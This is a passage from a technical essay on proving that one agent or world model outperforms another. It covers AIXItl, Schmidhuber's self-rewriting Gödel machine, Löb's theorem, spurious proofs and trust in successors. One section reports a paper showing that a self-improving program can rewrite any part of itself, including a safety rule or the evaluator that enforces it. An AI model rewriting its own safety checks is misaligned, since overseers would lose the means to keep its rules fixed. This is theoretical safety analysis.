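The theorem also concerns only claims, and AIXItl can earn less than the claim it acts on. Suppose that on Monday, program 1 correctly claims 10 points for a delivery that takes two days. On Tuesday it would still earn the 10 points if it continued, but it can now justify a claim of only 3. Program 2 correctly claims 4 for a different job, so AIXItl drops the half-finished delivery and earns 4 points instead of 10. Monday's claim was still correct, because it was about what program 1 would earn if it kept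 choosing the actions.

Hutter discusses a related difficulty: a program has to be able to continue what another program started, which he compares to taking over a stranger's game of chess. He expects no problem when the environment consists of separate episodes, since a better program can then take over between episodes.

### Two models inside AIXItl

Now take two programs with the same planner and the same procedure for computing claims, but different models. Neither can simply claim the reward its own model predicts, because the model may be too optimistic. The definition of the mixture offers a simple way to turn a prediction into a valid claim. (This example is not Hutter's.) If a model is a program of n bits that has reproduced the history so far, it is one of the terms in ξ and contributes its predicted reward times 2^(−n). The other terms cannot be negative, so

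w = 2^(−n) × predicted reward

is a valid claim. If the history contradicts the model, the claim is 0.

Suppose one map of the town takes 20 bits and predicts 3 points for its agent, while a second takes 22 bits and predicts 10. Their claims are about 2.9 and 2.4 millionths, so AIXItl follows the first map. If the second map took only 21 bits, its claim would be about 4.8 millionths, and AIXItl would follow it instead. A model that is one bit longer must predict twice the reward to make an equal claim.

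With these programs, AIXItl ranks models by both their brevity and the reward they predict, so predicting more reward raises a model's rank until some observation contradicts the model. A proved comparison in the real environment does not have this weakness. Longer and slower programs reduce it because they can add up the contributions of many models that fit the history. Such a program's claim for a policy is then at least as high as the claim based on any single one of those models.

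Both claims can be valid even if both maps are wrong about the real town, because V(p, ξ | h) is an average over all computable environments. A designer can therefore prove such claims while knowing nothing about the town. AIXItl's axioms do not include what she does know, but according to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, she can present it to the agent as data in the first few cycles, in any format. The limit on AIXI's total prediction error then depends only on how many more bits it takes to describe the environment. If a town takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 200 once the agent has a survey, the limit falls from 693 to about 139.

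A high value under ξ is evidence about the real environment only if ξ is a sensible average. Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI depends only slightly on the programming language used to measure program lengths, and that he believed his order was a reliable measure of intelligence. He and Leike later showed that a suitable language can bring even an agent that does nothing close to the top score, which is evidence against both claims. The proofs inside AIXItl remain correct under such a language, but they would be of little use to a robot in a real town.

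### A machine that may rewrite all of its software

A Gödel machine needs no preparation before its first action. It begins with whatever problem solver the designer supplies, such as a planner with a world model, and runs a proof searcher alongside it. The machine stores both in memory that it can overwrite. It is designed to maximise a utility function u, typically the expected total reward from the present until the end of its life. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal statement can refer to itself.

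The proof searcher starts from axioms that the designer wrote into the software. Some describe the hardware, for example by stating that the instruction counter goes up by one unless the program jumps. Others specify what resources each computation uses and which inputs count as rewards. In Schmidhuber's example, the total reward increases by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Further axioms give the utility function, the laws of arithmetic and probability, and the initial contents of memory, including the machine's own code. A program can contain instructions for printing its own text, so the axioms can describe the code that contains them without circularity.

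The axioms about the environment can be as weak or as strong as the designer's knowledge. They may specify only that some computable probability distribution generates the inputs, or they may determine every input. The typical utility function takes its expectation over a distribution μ, which may be known only to belong to a set M. In a proved comparison, M corresponds to the environments that fit the axioms T.

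AIXItl goes through all possible proofs mechanically. The Gödel machine's initial searcher instead runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A short technique can write a long proof if the proof has a regular pattern. Each technique has a probability P, and in phase i of the search it may run for up to 2^i × P steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets 128 steps in phase 10 and 256 in phase 11. A technique can add an axiom to its proof, apply a rule of inference, delete an earlier theorem to save space, or propose a piece of replacement code. A technique cannot write an invalid proof, because the instructions that extend a proof add only correct theorems.

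A technique can also read part of the machine's memory and record the contents as a timestamped theorem. This lets the machine use its sensor readings as premises. If an engineer's report on a bridge arrives as input, the machine can state as a theorem that it received those words. It still needs an axiom that connects such reports with the condition of bridges.

### The target theorem

The search is for a proof of a target theorem, which has the form

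u(switch to the new code at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The time t₁ lies in the future because checking and switching take time. When a technique derives a target theorem, the machine checks whether enough time is left before t₁. If so, it sets a switch bit, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to the new code, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

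The right-hand side of the inequality is the utility of keeping the old software, which continues to search, so it already accounts for any replacement the old searcher might find later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem depends on this. It states that if u can be written formally and the axioms are consistent, every switch the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. If waiting were at least as good, the inequality would be false and the machine could not prove it.

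Suppose a robot has 100 days left and earns 0.5 points a day. Its searcher finds new code that earns 0.8 a day, and ten more days of searching would find code that earns 1 a day. If the new code deletes the searcher, switching earns 80 points. Waiting for the better code earns 5 + 90 = 95 points, so there is no target theorem. A version of the new code that leaves the searcher running would earn 8 + 90 = 98 points, and the machine could switch to that version if it finds a proof.

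The theorem is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. It does not establish how good the machine becomes, or whether it ever switches. A machine that never finds a target theorem satisfies it too. Assuming that the axioms are consistent also does not guarantee a real gain, because consistent axioms can still be false, as they would be if the engineer were wrong about the bridge.

### Replacing one world model by another

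The delivery robot that chooses between an old bridge and a detour could be a Gödel machine. Its problem solver is an exact planner with model A, in which the bridge never collapses. The payoffs are still 1 point for a safe crossing, −10 for a collapse and 0.5 for the detour. The axioms include the engineer's finding that the real probability p of a collapse lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The robot has n trips left and can use only these two routes.

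The searcher proposes code that overwrites the 0 in the model with 0.5. This turns model A into model B. The code leaves the planner alone but deletes the proof searcher, and running it uses up computing time that costs 0.1 points. The next trip starts immediately after t₁, too soon for any other switch. A proof of the target theorem can then go like this:

1. From the axioms about the hardware and the initial memory, derive that the planner chooses the bridge when the model contains 0 and the detour when it contains 0.5.
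2. From the payoffs and the engineer's range, derive that crossing is worth at most −0.1 per trip. No behaviour can therefore earn more than 0.5 per trip on average.
3. If the machine switches, it takes the detour on all n trips and earns 0.5n − 0.1.
4. If it does not switch, it crosses the bridge on the next trip and earns at most −0.1. Whatever its searcher finds afterwards, it earns at most 0.5 on each of the other n − 1 trips. The total is at most 0.5n − 0.6.

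Switching is better by at least 0.5 points, so the machine replaces model A with model B. The proof doesn't require a prediction of what the searcher would have found, because the upper bound in step 4 covers every possibility. Not switching would have let the robot learn more about p by crossing the bridge, but that information has no value here because crossing is a mistake for every p in the range.

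Deleting the searcher is harmless in this small world because nothing remains to be improved. Schmidhuber gives a similar case, where the best behaviour is to repeat one rewarding action forever. He expects that the machine will usually keep its searcher and change only parts of its software, because the benefit of a limited change is often easier to prove. His example is a hungry agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, when the shops close at 8:30. The agent only has to prove that it should leave now, and it can plan the route on the way.

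The machine can justify some replacements without knowing anything about the environment except the value of time. If a new model makes the same predictions as the old one in half the time, the planner chooses the same actions or gets further in its search. The machine can prove that the faster model is better without calculating either utility, by showing that the time saved is worth more than the time the switch takes.

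### How a target theorem differs from a proved comparison

A target theorem about two models is close to a proved comparison between the agents built from them, but either can hold without the other. In the bridge example, the agent built from B is provably better, but if the machine had only one trip left, switching lost it 4 points and p were at most 0.4, it would be right to keep model A because it could gain at most 3.9 points. Keeping the current model can also be right when a better one may become available later, as in the example with 100 days.

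Conversely, the machine may switch to a model whose agent chooses worse routes, if that model is quick enough to leave the searcher more time to find something better. The two criteria agree if switching takes no time or other resources and the machine will make no other changes, whether or not it switches.

They also leave similar gaps. After the less thorough inspection, which puts p between 0.02 and 0.4, no proof can show that the detour is better. A designer with two unranked models still has to pick one, but the Gödel machine keeps the model it already has. A robot that started with A will cross the bridge until something changes, and one that started with B will take the detour, even though both have the same axioms.

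The designer can close this gap through the utility function, since Schmidhuber allows a machine to maximise its worst-case performance instead of its expected reward. The choice then becomes a comparison of guarantees. In the worst case for the crossing robot, p is 0.4 and crossing on the next trip is worth −3.4 points, so the robot can again prove that it should switch to B. Alternatively, the designer can add an axiom that gives each p in the range a probability. If all are equally likely, p averages 0.21, crossing is worth −1.31 points, and the robot can prove that it should switch.

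### What each design proves

| | AIXItl | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| Statement proved | This program never claims more than its value | Switching to this code is better than not switching |
| Environment | The universal mixture ξ | Any environment that fits the designer's axioms |
| Time of the proof search | Once, before the first action | Alongside the agent's other work |
| If a program has no proof | It never gets to choose an action | The old software stays in charge |
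| Kind of ranking | Comparison of guarantees | Proved comparison between two futures |

The Gödel machine is closer to the criterion because it compares two alternatives directly, so uncertainty that affects both can cancel out, and because its proofs concern the environment that the designer has described. AIXItl has the advantage that its programs are always comparable, because each one outputs a number in every cycle. It can therefore pick an action even when all the bounds are poor, but the choice is arbitrary if no program can justify more than 0.

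Schmidhuber also stresses that AIXItl's proof searcher is fixed, whereas a Gödel machine can speed up its own searcher if it proves that this is worthwhile. He suggests that a Gödel machine could start with AIXItl as its problem solver. Suppose the environment gives the maximum reward for repeatedly pressing a lever, and simple axioms describe this. A short proof would then show that the machine should abandon AIXItl's long preparation and press the lever.

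Neither design can use an improvement it cannot prove. In AIXItl, a program may be a valid approximation but have no proof of at most L bits, or no proof at all. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which a Gödel machine never proves a target theorem. He replies that humans will not find a provably good rewrite either if none exists. This is true but does not answer the objection, because people seldom wait for a proof. An engineer who believes that p is almost certainly above 1/22 will avoid the bridge, and will usually be right.

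### Attempts to build them

Nobody seems to have published a run of AIXItl. Hutter wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments, because the number of programs doubles with every added bit of length. The simulated agents of Veness and colleagues and of Aslanides and colleagues approximate AIXI without searching for proofs, so their results are evidence about planning with mixtures but not about choosing by proof.

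In *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011) considered how to build a Gödel machine. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Steunebrink, then a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, how far the project had got. The design had three processes: a solver that does useful tasks, a searcher that looks for provable improvements, and a scheduler that divides computing time between them. The searcher could inspect and change all three.

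To run these processes, Steunebrink had written Sleight, a programming system in which code can read and change its own instructions, variables and unfinished function calls while it runs. Inspecting a running program can change the state being inspected, so Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, it could pause at about 50 million points per second. By default, the system stops a process before another process inspects it. A process could disable itself with a bad change, but it could not crash the whole system.

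Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved, but the Gödel machine itself was still "ongoing work". The next task was to give a program running on Sleight a formal description of how Sleight executes programs, which corresponds to Schmidhuber's hardware axioms. He mentioned Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, as a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle running code that included the prover itself. By then the project had shown that software can give a program safe access to its own workings, which a Gödel machine needs but which is not enough for it to choose by proof. The interview reports no proof of a target theorem and no self-rewrite that followed from one.

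Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was not too optimistic about writing an ultimate algorithm, starting it and waiting for results. He thought people might have to raise such systems more like children, testing and correcting them along the way, and he was working on another architecture with that in mind.

### The link to language models

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) connects the Gödel machine with a more general type of self-improving program. This program has access to its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of the code. The evaluation can be of any kind, such as a test score. The paper proves that replacing the evaluator with a checker for target theorems, and the modifier with Schmidhuber's proof searcher, makes the program equivalent to a Gödel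 machine, meaning that both start from the same code, make the same changes in the same order, and behave identically between changes. The global optimality theorem therefore applies to both.

The equivalence is not very surprising, since the two replacement parts come from the Gödel machine. Without them, a self-improving program has no such guarantee. The paper also proves that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it reaches a given level of performance, if some programs reach it and others do not. This does not rule out a proof about two particular programs, such as the robots with models A and B.

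Zhang and colleagues also prove that the more general program can change any part of itself through some series of rewrites, including a safety rule or the evaluator that enforces it. They conclude that only something outside the program, which it cannot write to, can keep a rule fixed unconditionally. The same applies to the text of a Gödel machine's axioms, and any proved ranking of its models depends on those axioms. A Gödel machine can replace its axioms or its utility function only after proving, by the old ones, that this is an improvement, which is a strong protection as long as the old axioms are true.

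None of these theorems is about an existing language model. The paper states that its construction does not show that current models contain such a mechanism. It also notes that practical self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, no longer require a proof and rely on statistical estimates or test scores instead.

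## Why the proof search cannot be run in full

Given any two models, a complete proof search would either find a proof that the agent built from one beats the agent built from the other or report that no such proof exists. Four obstacles prevent this. First, no algorithm can settle every comparison, and some true rankings have no proof. Faster computers cannot change either fact. Second, even where a proof exists, finding it may take more computation than anyone has, although computation has been getting cheaper. Third, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb places an absolute limit on agents that reason about their own proofs or actions, although a designer can often avoid the situations where it applies. Fourth, a proof about a real environment needs true axioms about that environment, and nobody has a complete set.

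### Comparisons that no algorithm can settle

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. An algorithm that could settle every comparison between two agents could also solve this halting problem.

To see why, take any program p and build a machine with two levers. The left lever pays 1 point the first time an agent pulls it and nothing afterwards. Inside the machine, a computer runs p, one step per round. The right lever pays nothing while p is running. If p halts, the next pull of the right lever pays 2 points, and after that it never pays again. One agent always pulls the left lever and the other always pulls the right. (An exact planner produces these two agents from a model in which only the left lever pays and a model in which only the right one does.) Over an endless run without discounting, their values are

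V(left) = 1

V(right) = 2 if p halts, and 0 if p runs forever

The right-pulling agent is better exactly when p halts. An algorithm that always identified the better agent would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The agents and the machine are simple, and a computer can quickly simulate any single round.

The difficulty is that the agents run forever. If they stopped after 1,000 rounds, the designer could run p for 1,000 steps and compare the scores. Discounting helps nearly as much. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards after the first 100 rounds total less than 0.0003 points, so a larger gap at that point settles the comparison. A long enough simulation will reveal any difference between the two discounted values. Only an exact tie would make the simulation run forever, and the designer can avoid that by ignoring differences below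 a small margin.

However, all this assumes that the axioms fully describe the environment. Usually they are consistent with many environments, and then even a problem with a single decision can be undecidable. Suppose there is an endless row of numbered towns, each with an old bridge and a detour. In town n, the bridge collapses if the program p halts within n steps and holds otherwise. For any one town, the designer can run p for n steps to see which route is better. But crossing is better in every town exactly when p never halts, and no algorithm can decide whether that is true for every p.

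Planning theorists have studied the related question of whether any policy reaches a given value in partly observed decision problems, where the environment has finitely many states and the agent receives only imperfect signals about the current one. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that this question is PSPACE-complete when the run is no longer than the number of states. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Every known method for these hardest problems takes exponential time in the worst case. For endless runs, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

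These results are about finding a good policy, which is harder than comparing two given ones. If the designer knows all the probabilities and each robot has finitely many internal states, she can calculate both discounted values by solving linear equations, as in the three-cell corridor. The results still matter for a proved comparison because the agent builder may itself have to find a good policy. An exact planner for an endless run may have to solve an undecidable problem before it can choose its first action, and the designer cannot compare agents if she cannot work out what they do.

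Some uncomputable answers can still be found by a program that keeps revising its guess and eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that no such program exists for AIXI's actions. One does exist for a version of AIXI that only has to come within a fixed margin of the best value, because the program no longer has to decide between actions of almost equal value.

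### True rankings without proofs

The lever machine also shows that some true rankings have no proof from T. Suppose that T proves only true statements, and that it proves every true comparison between the two lever-pulling agents. The designer could then list proofs until she found one showing that the left-pulling agent is better or that the right-pulling agent is. For every p, one of these statements is true, so her search would always end and would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so T cannot prove every true comparison. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

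If p halts, a record of its run is a proof. Proofs are therefore missing only for programs that never halt, and for those programs the left-pulling agent is better.

One such program, p, searches through all the consequences of T and halts if it finds a contradiction. If T is consistent, p never halts and the left-pulling agent earns more. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so T cannot prove that this agent is better. The designer can make this provable by adding the consistency of T as a new axiom, but the larger system cannot prove the same comparison for a program that searches its own consequences for a contradiction.

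Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that no computable probability distribution can be consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. If a program starts with a computable distribution and simply updates it on each new theorem, the probabilities it assigns to unproved statements can keep rising and falling forever.

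Schmidhuber's discussion of Rice's theorem bears on how often a designer would meet such a case. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Schmidhuber concedes that on a strict reading only trivial improvements to a program might be provable. He replies that the theorem is about infinite sets of possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. His reply holds for the lever machine, where a limit of 1,000 rounds makes the comparison easy. But a limit only guarantees that some calculation gives the answer, and for two planners in a whole town, that calculation may be far too long to carry out.

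### The cost of finding a proof

The simplest proof search writes down every string of bits, shortest first, and checks whether it encodes a proof of the wanted statement. Each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. For a length of 1,000 bits there are

2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹

candidates, and 1,000 bits are only 125 characters of text. A computer that checked a billion billion strings per second would need a year to get through those of up to about 84 bits, or ten characters. A computer a million times faster would reach about 104 bits in the same year. A formal proof about two robots has to follow the planner's code step by step, so it could easily run to thousands of lines.

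The designer also cannot compute in advance when to stop searching. No computable formula gives, for every statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof if it has one. With such a formula, she could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every string up to that length. She could then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Mathematicians look for proofs by trying methods that have worked on similar problems, and a program can do the same instead of enumerating strings. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tests short programs that write proofs. He shows that if one of these programs would find the proof by itself, the searcher needs at most about 1/P times as many steps, where P is the probability the searcher gives to that program. A 30-bit program has a probability of about one in a billion, so the search could take a billion times as long as running the program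 alone. For a 200-bit program, the factor is about 10⁶⁰. Running times are usually stated without constant factors like this one, but it still affects how long the robot's search could take.

An extended version of the searcher keeps each program that has led to a proof and spends half of its time on new programs that begin with the most recent one it kept. If the bridges in two towns need similar proofs, the searcher can then find the second proof in much less time than the first.

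Modern provers learn which moves to try first. If a proof has 50 steps and 1,000 moves are possible at each step, a blind search has 10¹⁵⁰ candidates. If a neural network always ranks the right move among its first two suggestions, about 10¹⁵ candidates remain, which a large computer can manage. Bad suggestions only waste time, because a proof checker rejects every invalid step.

No such method is guaranteed to be fast for every statement. Deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length is an NP-complete problem, so a method that was always fast would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which none is known, and most computer scientists believe this is impossible. Guided search does well on statements that resemble those it has learned from, but it may do little better than enumeration on unfamiliar ones. If it fails to find a proof, the designer cannot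 conclude that there is none.

### What stronger provers change

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. Scores have also risen on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced the same year. These scores are weaker evidence about proofs than the Lean results because FrontierMath checks final answers.

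Given these results, the figure of 10³⁰¹ is a poor guide to which proofs a machine can find, because it assumes blind enumeration, which these systems do not use.

A strong prover could make it worthwhile for a designer to attempt comparisons that would once have taken an expert months. She could also try many sets of axioms. In the bridge example, the proof does not need p to be between 0.1 and 0.4, because the detour is better whenever p is above 1/22. If a prover found this weaker condition, the engineer could do a quicker inspection. The designer would not have to trust the prover, because Lean checks each proof.

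If the axioms put p between 0.02 and 0.4, neither robot is provably better, and a stronger prover or more computing power will not change that. A prover also cannot inspect the bridge or guarantee that a formal statement means what the designer intended. Success in mathematics may not carry over to agents, because mathematicians tend to study short statements with some structure to exploit. A comparison between two planners that each contain a billion learned numbers may be true only because of how all those numbers happen to combine, in which case it might have no short proof.

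### Trusting a successor

Suppose a Gödel machine evaluates a switch to new code that will keep searching for proofs from the same axioms T and acting on what it finds. The machine cannot predict every proof the new code will find, so it needs a general argument that the code will make good decisions. Surprisingly, the machine cannot prove that everything T proves is true, so it cannot rely on the obvious argument that the new code will decide well because it acts only on what it has proved.

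Here □P means "P has a proof from T". To rely on the new code about P, the machine has to prove □P → P (if P has a proof, then P is true). Löb's theorem of 1955 states that if T proves □P → P, then T also proves P. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore show that its proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can already prove that statement.

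The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to □S → P. Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves provides one.

1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then □S → P has a proof too, because it is equivalent to S. So does □S, because T can check the proof of S line by line. Together they give a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves □S → □P.
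3. From steps 1 and 2, T proves □S → P.
4. This is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. T can check that proof, so it proves □S. With step 3, it proves P.

A consistent T cannot prove □P → P (if T proves P, then P is true) for every P, because it would then prove every statement, including 1 = 2. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which P is 1 = 2, since □P → P then means that T is consistent.

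The same problem affects reasoning about knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics for these subjects become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

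One remedy is to give a self-improving machine an extra axiom stating that whatever the new code's axioms prove is true. The machine can then rely on the new code's proofs, but the new code must lack that extra axiom. A line of ten successors would need ten layers of such axioms, and each machine would start with weaker axioms than the one before it.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept particular conclusions, rather than endorse in advance every judgement the successor might make. For this easier task, the paper adds a predicate for statements that an agent may assert. For a self-modifying machine, the restriction could mean that it cannot rewrite some parts of its code. This gives up some of what Schmidhuber wanted, since a Gödel machine may rewrite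 all of its software.

Weaker standards than proof might also help. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that estimates quantities from arguments and revises its estimates when it encounters better arguments. Löb's theorem does not seem to stop such a program from trusting itself, though the paper claims only that this is plausible.

Too much trust causes a different failure, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose a robot has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each morning it concludes that it can wait until tomorrow, because tomorrow's robot will make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow's robot concludes the same, so the button never gets pressed. Demski and Garrabrant note that the known solutions avoid both this paradox and the problem posed by Löb's theorem only for limited kinds of agents, such as those that stop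 once a result is good enough.

These problems don't arise when a designer compares two map-reading planners, because neither planner acts on proofs. They also didn't arise when the Gödel machine replaced model A with model B, because its new code no longer contained a proof searcher. Löb's theorem matters when the new code's behavior will depend on proofs that nobody has found yet.

### Proofs about one's own actions

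An agent can run into Löb's theorem without building a successor if it chooses actions by proving what they lead to. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a program that may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It has access to its own source code and searches for a proof of a statement of the form

"if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y"

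Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that it gets x if it takes the $5 and y if it takes the $10, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

Let P be the statement "if the program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

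1. Suppose P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program gets 5. The second half is also true, because in logic an if-statement with a false premise counts as true, and the program does not take the 10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. Anyone can prove this from the source code, so T proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves P. The program finds the proof and takes the 5.

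Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every statement in it is true, and the program never detects its mistake because it never takes the 10.

Probabilistic beliefs can mislead an agent in the same way. A comment on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagines a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An agent is 99% sure that if it takes action 1 it will earn 1, and that if it takes action 2 it will earn 5, so it takes action 2. Both if-statements turn out to be true, the first only because the agent doesn't take action 1, so scoring the agent's beliefs by their truth would not reveal the problem.

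One repair is to collect all the theorems a search can find and take the action with the highest proved payoff, as the agent in that article does. If a theorem gave too high a payoff for some action, the agent would take that action and the theorem would be false, which cannot happen if the axioms are true. A theorem that gives too low a payoff does no harm as long as the agent also finds the correct theorem for its best action. In the simple world with two bills, the agent would quickly find that taking the 10 is worth 10.

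Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that tries short proofs first, which also takes the 10 in the simple world. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly grow when the world becomes harder to predict. If the same two bills lie behind a complicated mechanism, the program may find the spurious proof first and not take the 10.

Another repair is to let the agent act against any proof about what it will do. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that an agent that accepts such proofs is vulnerable to spurious ones, while an agent that may defy them can fail at troll bridge problems. In these problems, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as in defiance of a proof that crossing ends in disaster. A proof of disaster would therefore guarantee disaster if the agent crossed, and by Löb's theorem this is enough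 for such a proof to exist. The agent then does not cross, although it could have crossed safely if there had been no proof.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour doesn't reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a right turn to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning. If it turns left only for this reason, it has learned nothing about the road on the right.

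Forcing the agent to try each action now and then, at moments it cannot predict, produces real evidence but can also mislead it. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a policy of stealing.

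The designer who ranks two models does not face this problem, because she proves things about the programs from the outside. The Gödel machine comes closer to facing it, because a target theorem is about the machine's own next move. However, Schmidhuber compares the utility of two hypothetical states, obtained by overwriting the switch bit with 1 or with 0, instead of using the premise "if I do not switch". This gives the machine something like the designer's outside view and should block the simplest spurious proofs. The comparison could still go wrong if the environment contained a copy of the machine or someone who could predict it, because overwriting the bit would leave the copy or the prediction unchanged.

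### Axioms that nobody has

In the bridge example, the engineer's range was enough because the rest of the world was simple. A real robot also deals with rain, other vehicles and its own failing battery, and a proof about its deliveries needs axioms about all of them. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent cannot hold an exact model of a world that contains it, because the model would have to include the agent, and therefore itself.

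The designer can try to specify a set of environments that is sure to include the real one. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks what set that could be. Scientists once believed that Newton's laws described reality, and present-day physics may also be mistaken or incomplete.

A computer can examine only a limited set of environment programs, which makes the problem worse. Soares considers a predictor that runs every environment program shorter than l bits for up to t steps per round. There are roughly two million programs of up to 20 bits, so with that limit the predictor may need two million times t steps. A world that contains the predictor needs at least as many. Every candidate stops at t steps, so none can be that world, and the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence. Soares gives AIXItl as an example of such a predictor.

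Even the division into agent and environment is an assumption that can fail. In Soares's Heating Up game, a box contains ten prizes. An agent may take one prize, or it may take all ten by opening the box with a code that requires a very long computation to find. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. If one program computes the code on the spot and another has it stored in memory, both can take the same action, but the first may overheat and get nothing while the second gets all ten prizes. The value V(π, μ) is the same for both programs because a policy π specifies only actions. Russell and Subramanian's notation includes the machine and its computation time, but the designer would also need axioms about the machine's heat.

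Axioms that describe only part of the environment can still support strong guarantees. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) study an agent that always acts on the most favourable environment that its observations have not ruled out. If the real environment is one of finitely many deterministic ones, they prove a bound on the number of steps in which the agent performs noticeably below the best possible level. This bound grows with the number of environments, but when partial laws generate the environments, it grows only with the number of laws.

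Suppose a town has 20 yes-or-no features that never change. About a million towns fit this description, but 40 laws, one for each possible value of each feature, are enough to generate them all. With γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and a tolerated shortfall of 0.1, the limit is about 48 million steps when counting towns and about 920 when counting laws. Both figures depend on the real town being in the set.

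According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a 2014 paper by Sunehag and Hutter also criticised logical reasoning as far less efficient than probabilistic methods for systems that interact with the real world. Hibbard goes further and calls logical certainty an illusion. He argues that an agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but that a proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities for future observations. Because those probabilities are arbitrary, the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

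Schmidhuber had answered the general worry in the 2006 version of his paper. The axioms may describe probabilities and expected rewards, and machine learning researchers regularly prove theorems about methods for uncertain environments. He thinks it is most realistic to describe even the machine's own hardware this way, because every physical computer makes errors. Using probabilities also makes the axioms less likely to be contradicted by events. If a bridge collapses, that contradicts an axiom that it will hold, and anything can be proved from a contradiction, but the collapse is consistent with an axiom that the bridge will hold with a probability of 0.9.

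This is a good answer to the objection that proof has no place in an uncertain world. It also shows that Hibbard's claim is slightly too strong, since the proof about the bridge needed only a range for p, not a distribution over it. But it does not answer the criticism about efficiency or make any axiom true. The engineer chose her range by assuming that this bridge rusts like others she has seen. If it doesn't, the robot may take the detour for years because of a valid proof.

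## Partial proofs and tests used in its place

Agents are much easier to compare when the environment is small. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. If it has finitely many states, a computer can calculate the exact value of a policy, so a designer can compare two agents without searching for a proof.

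### Exact comparisons in small environments

Suppose a delivery robot is always either on the road or in the workshop. If it drives fast, it earns 1 point a day and has a 10% chance of breaking down overnight. If it drives slowly, it earns 0.9 points and the chance is 2%. In the workshop it earns nothing, and each night the mechanics finish the repair with probability q. Let x be the value of driving fast for a robot that starts on the road, and y the value for one that starts in the workshop. With γ = 0.9,

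x = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9x + 0.1y)

y = 0.9 × (qx + (1 − q)y)

Each state contributes one equation and one unknown, and because γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. If q is 0.5, x is 8.59. The same calculation gives 8.71 for driving slowly, so the slow robot is better. Gaussian elimination takes about n³ steps for n states, which is quick for a thousand states. But a town with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states, too many to write down an equation for each.

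If the designer doesn't know q, she can solve the equations with q left in. The values from the road are then

fast: 10(1 + 9q) / (1.9 + 9q)

slow: 9(1 + 9q) / (1.18 + 9q)

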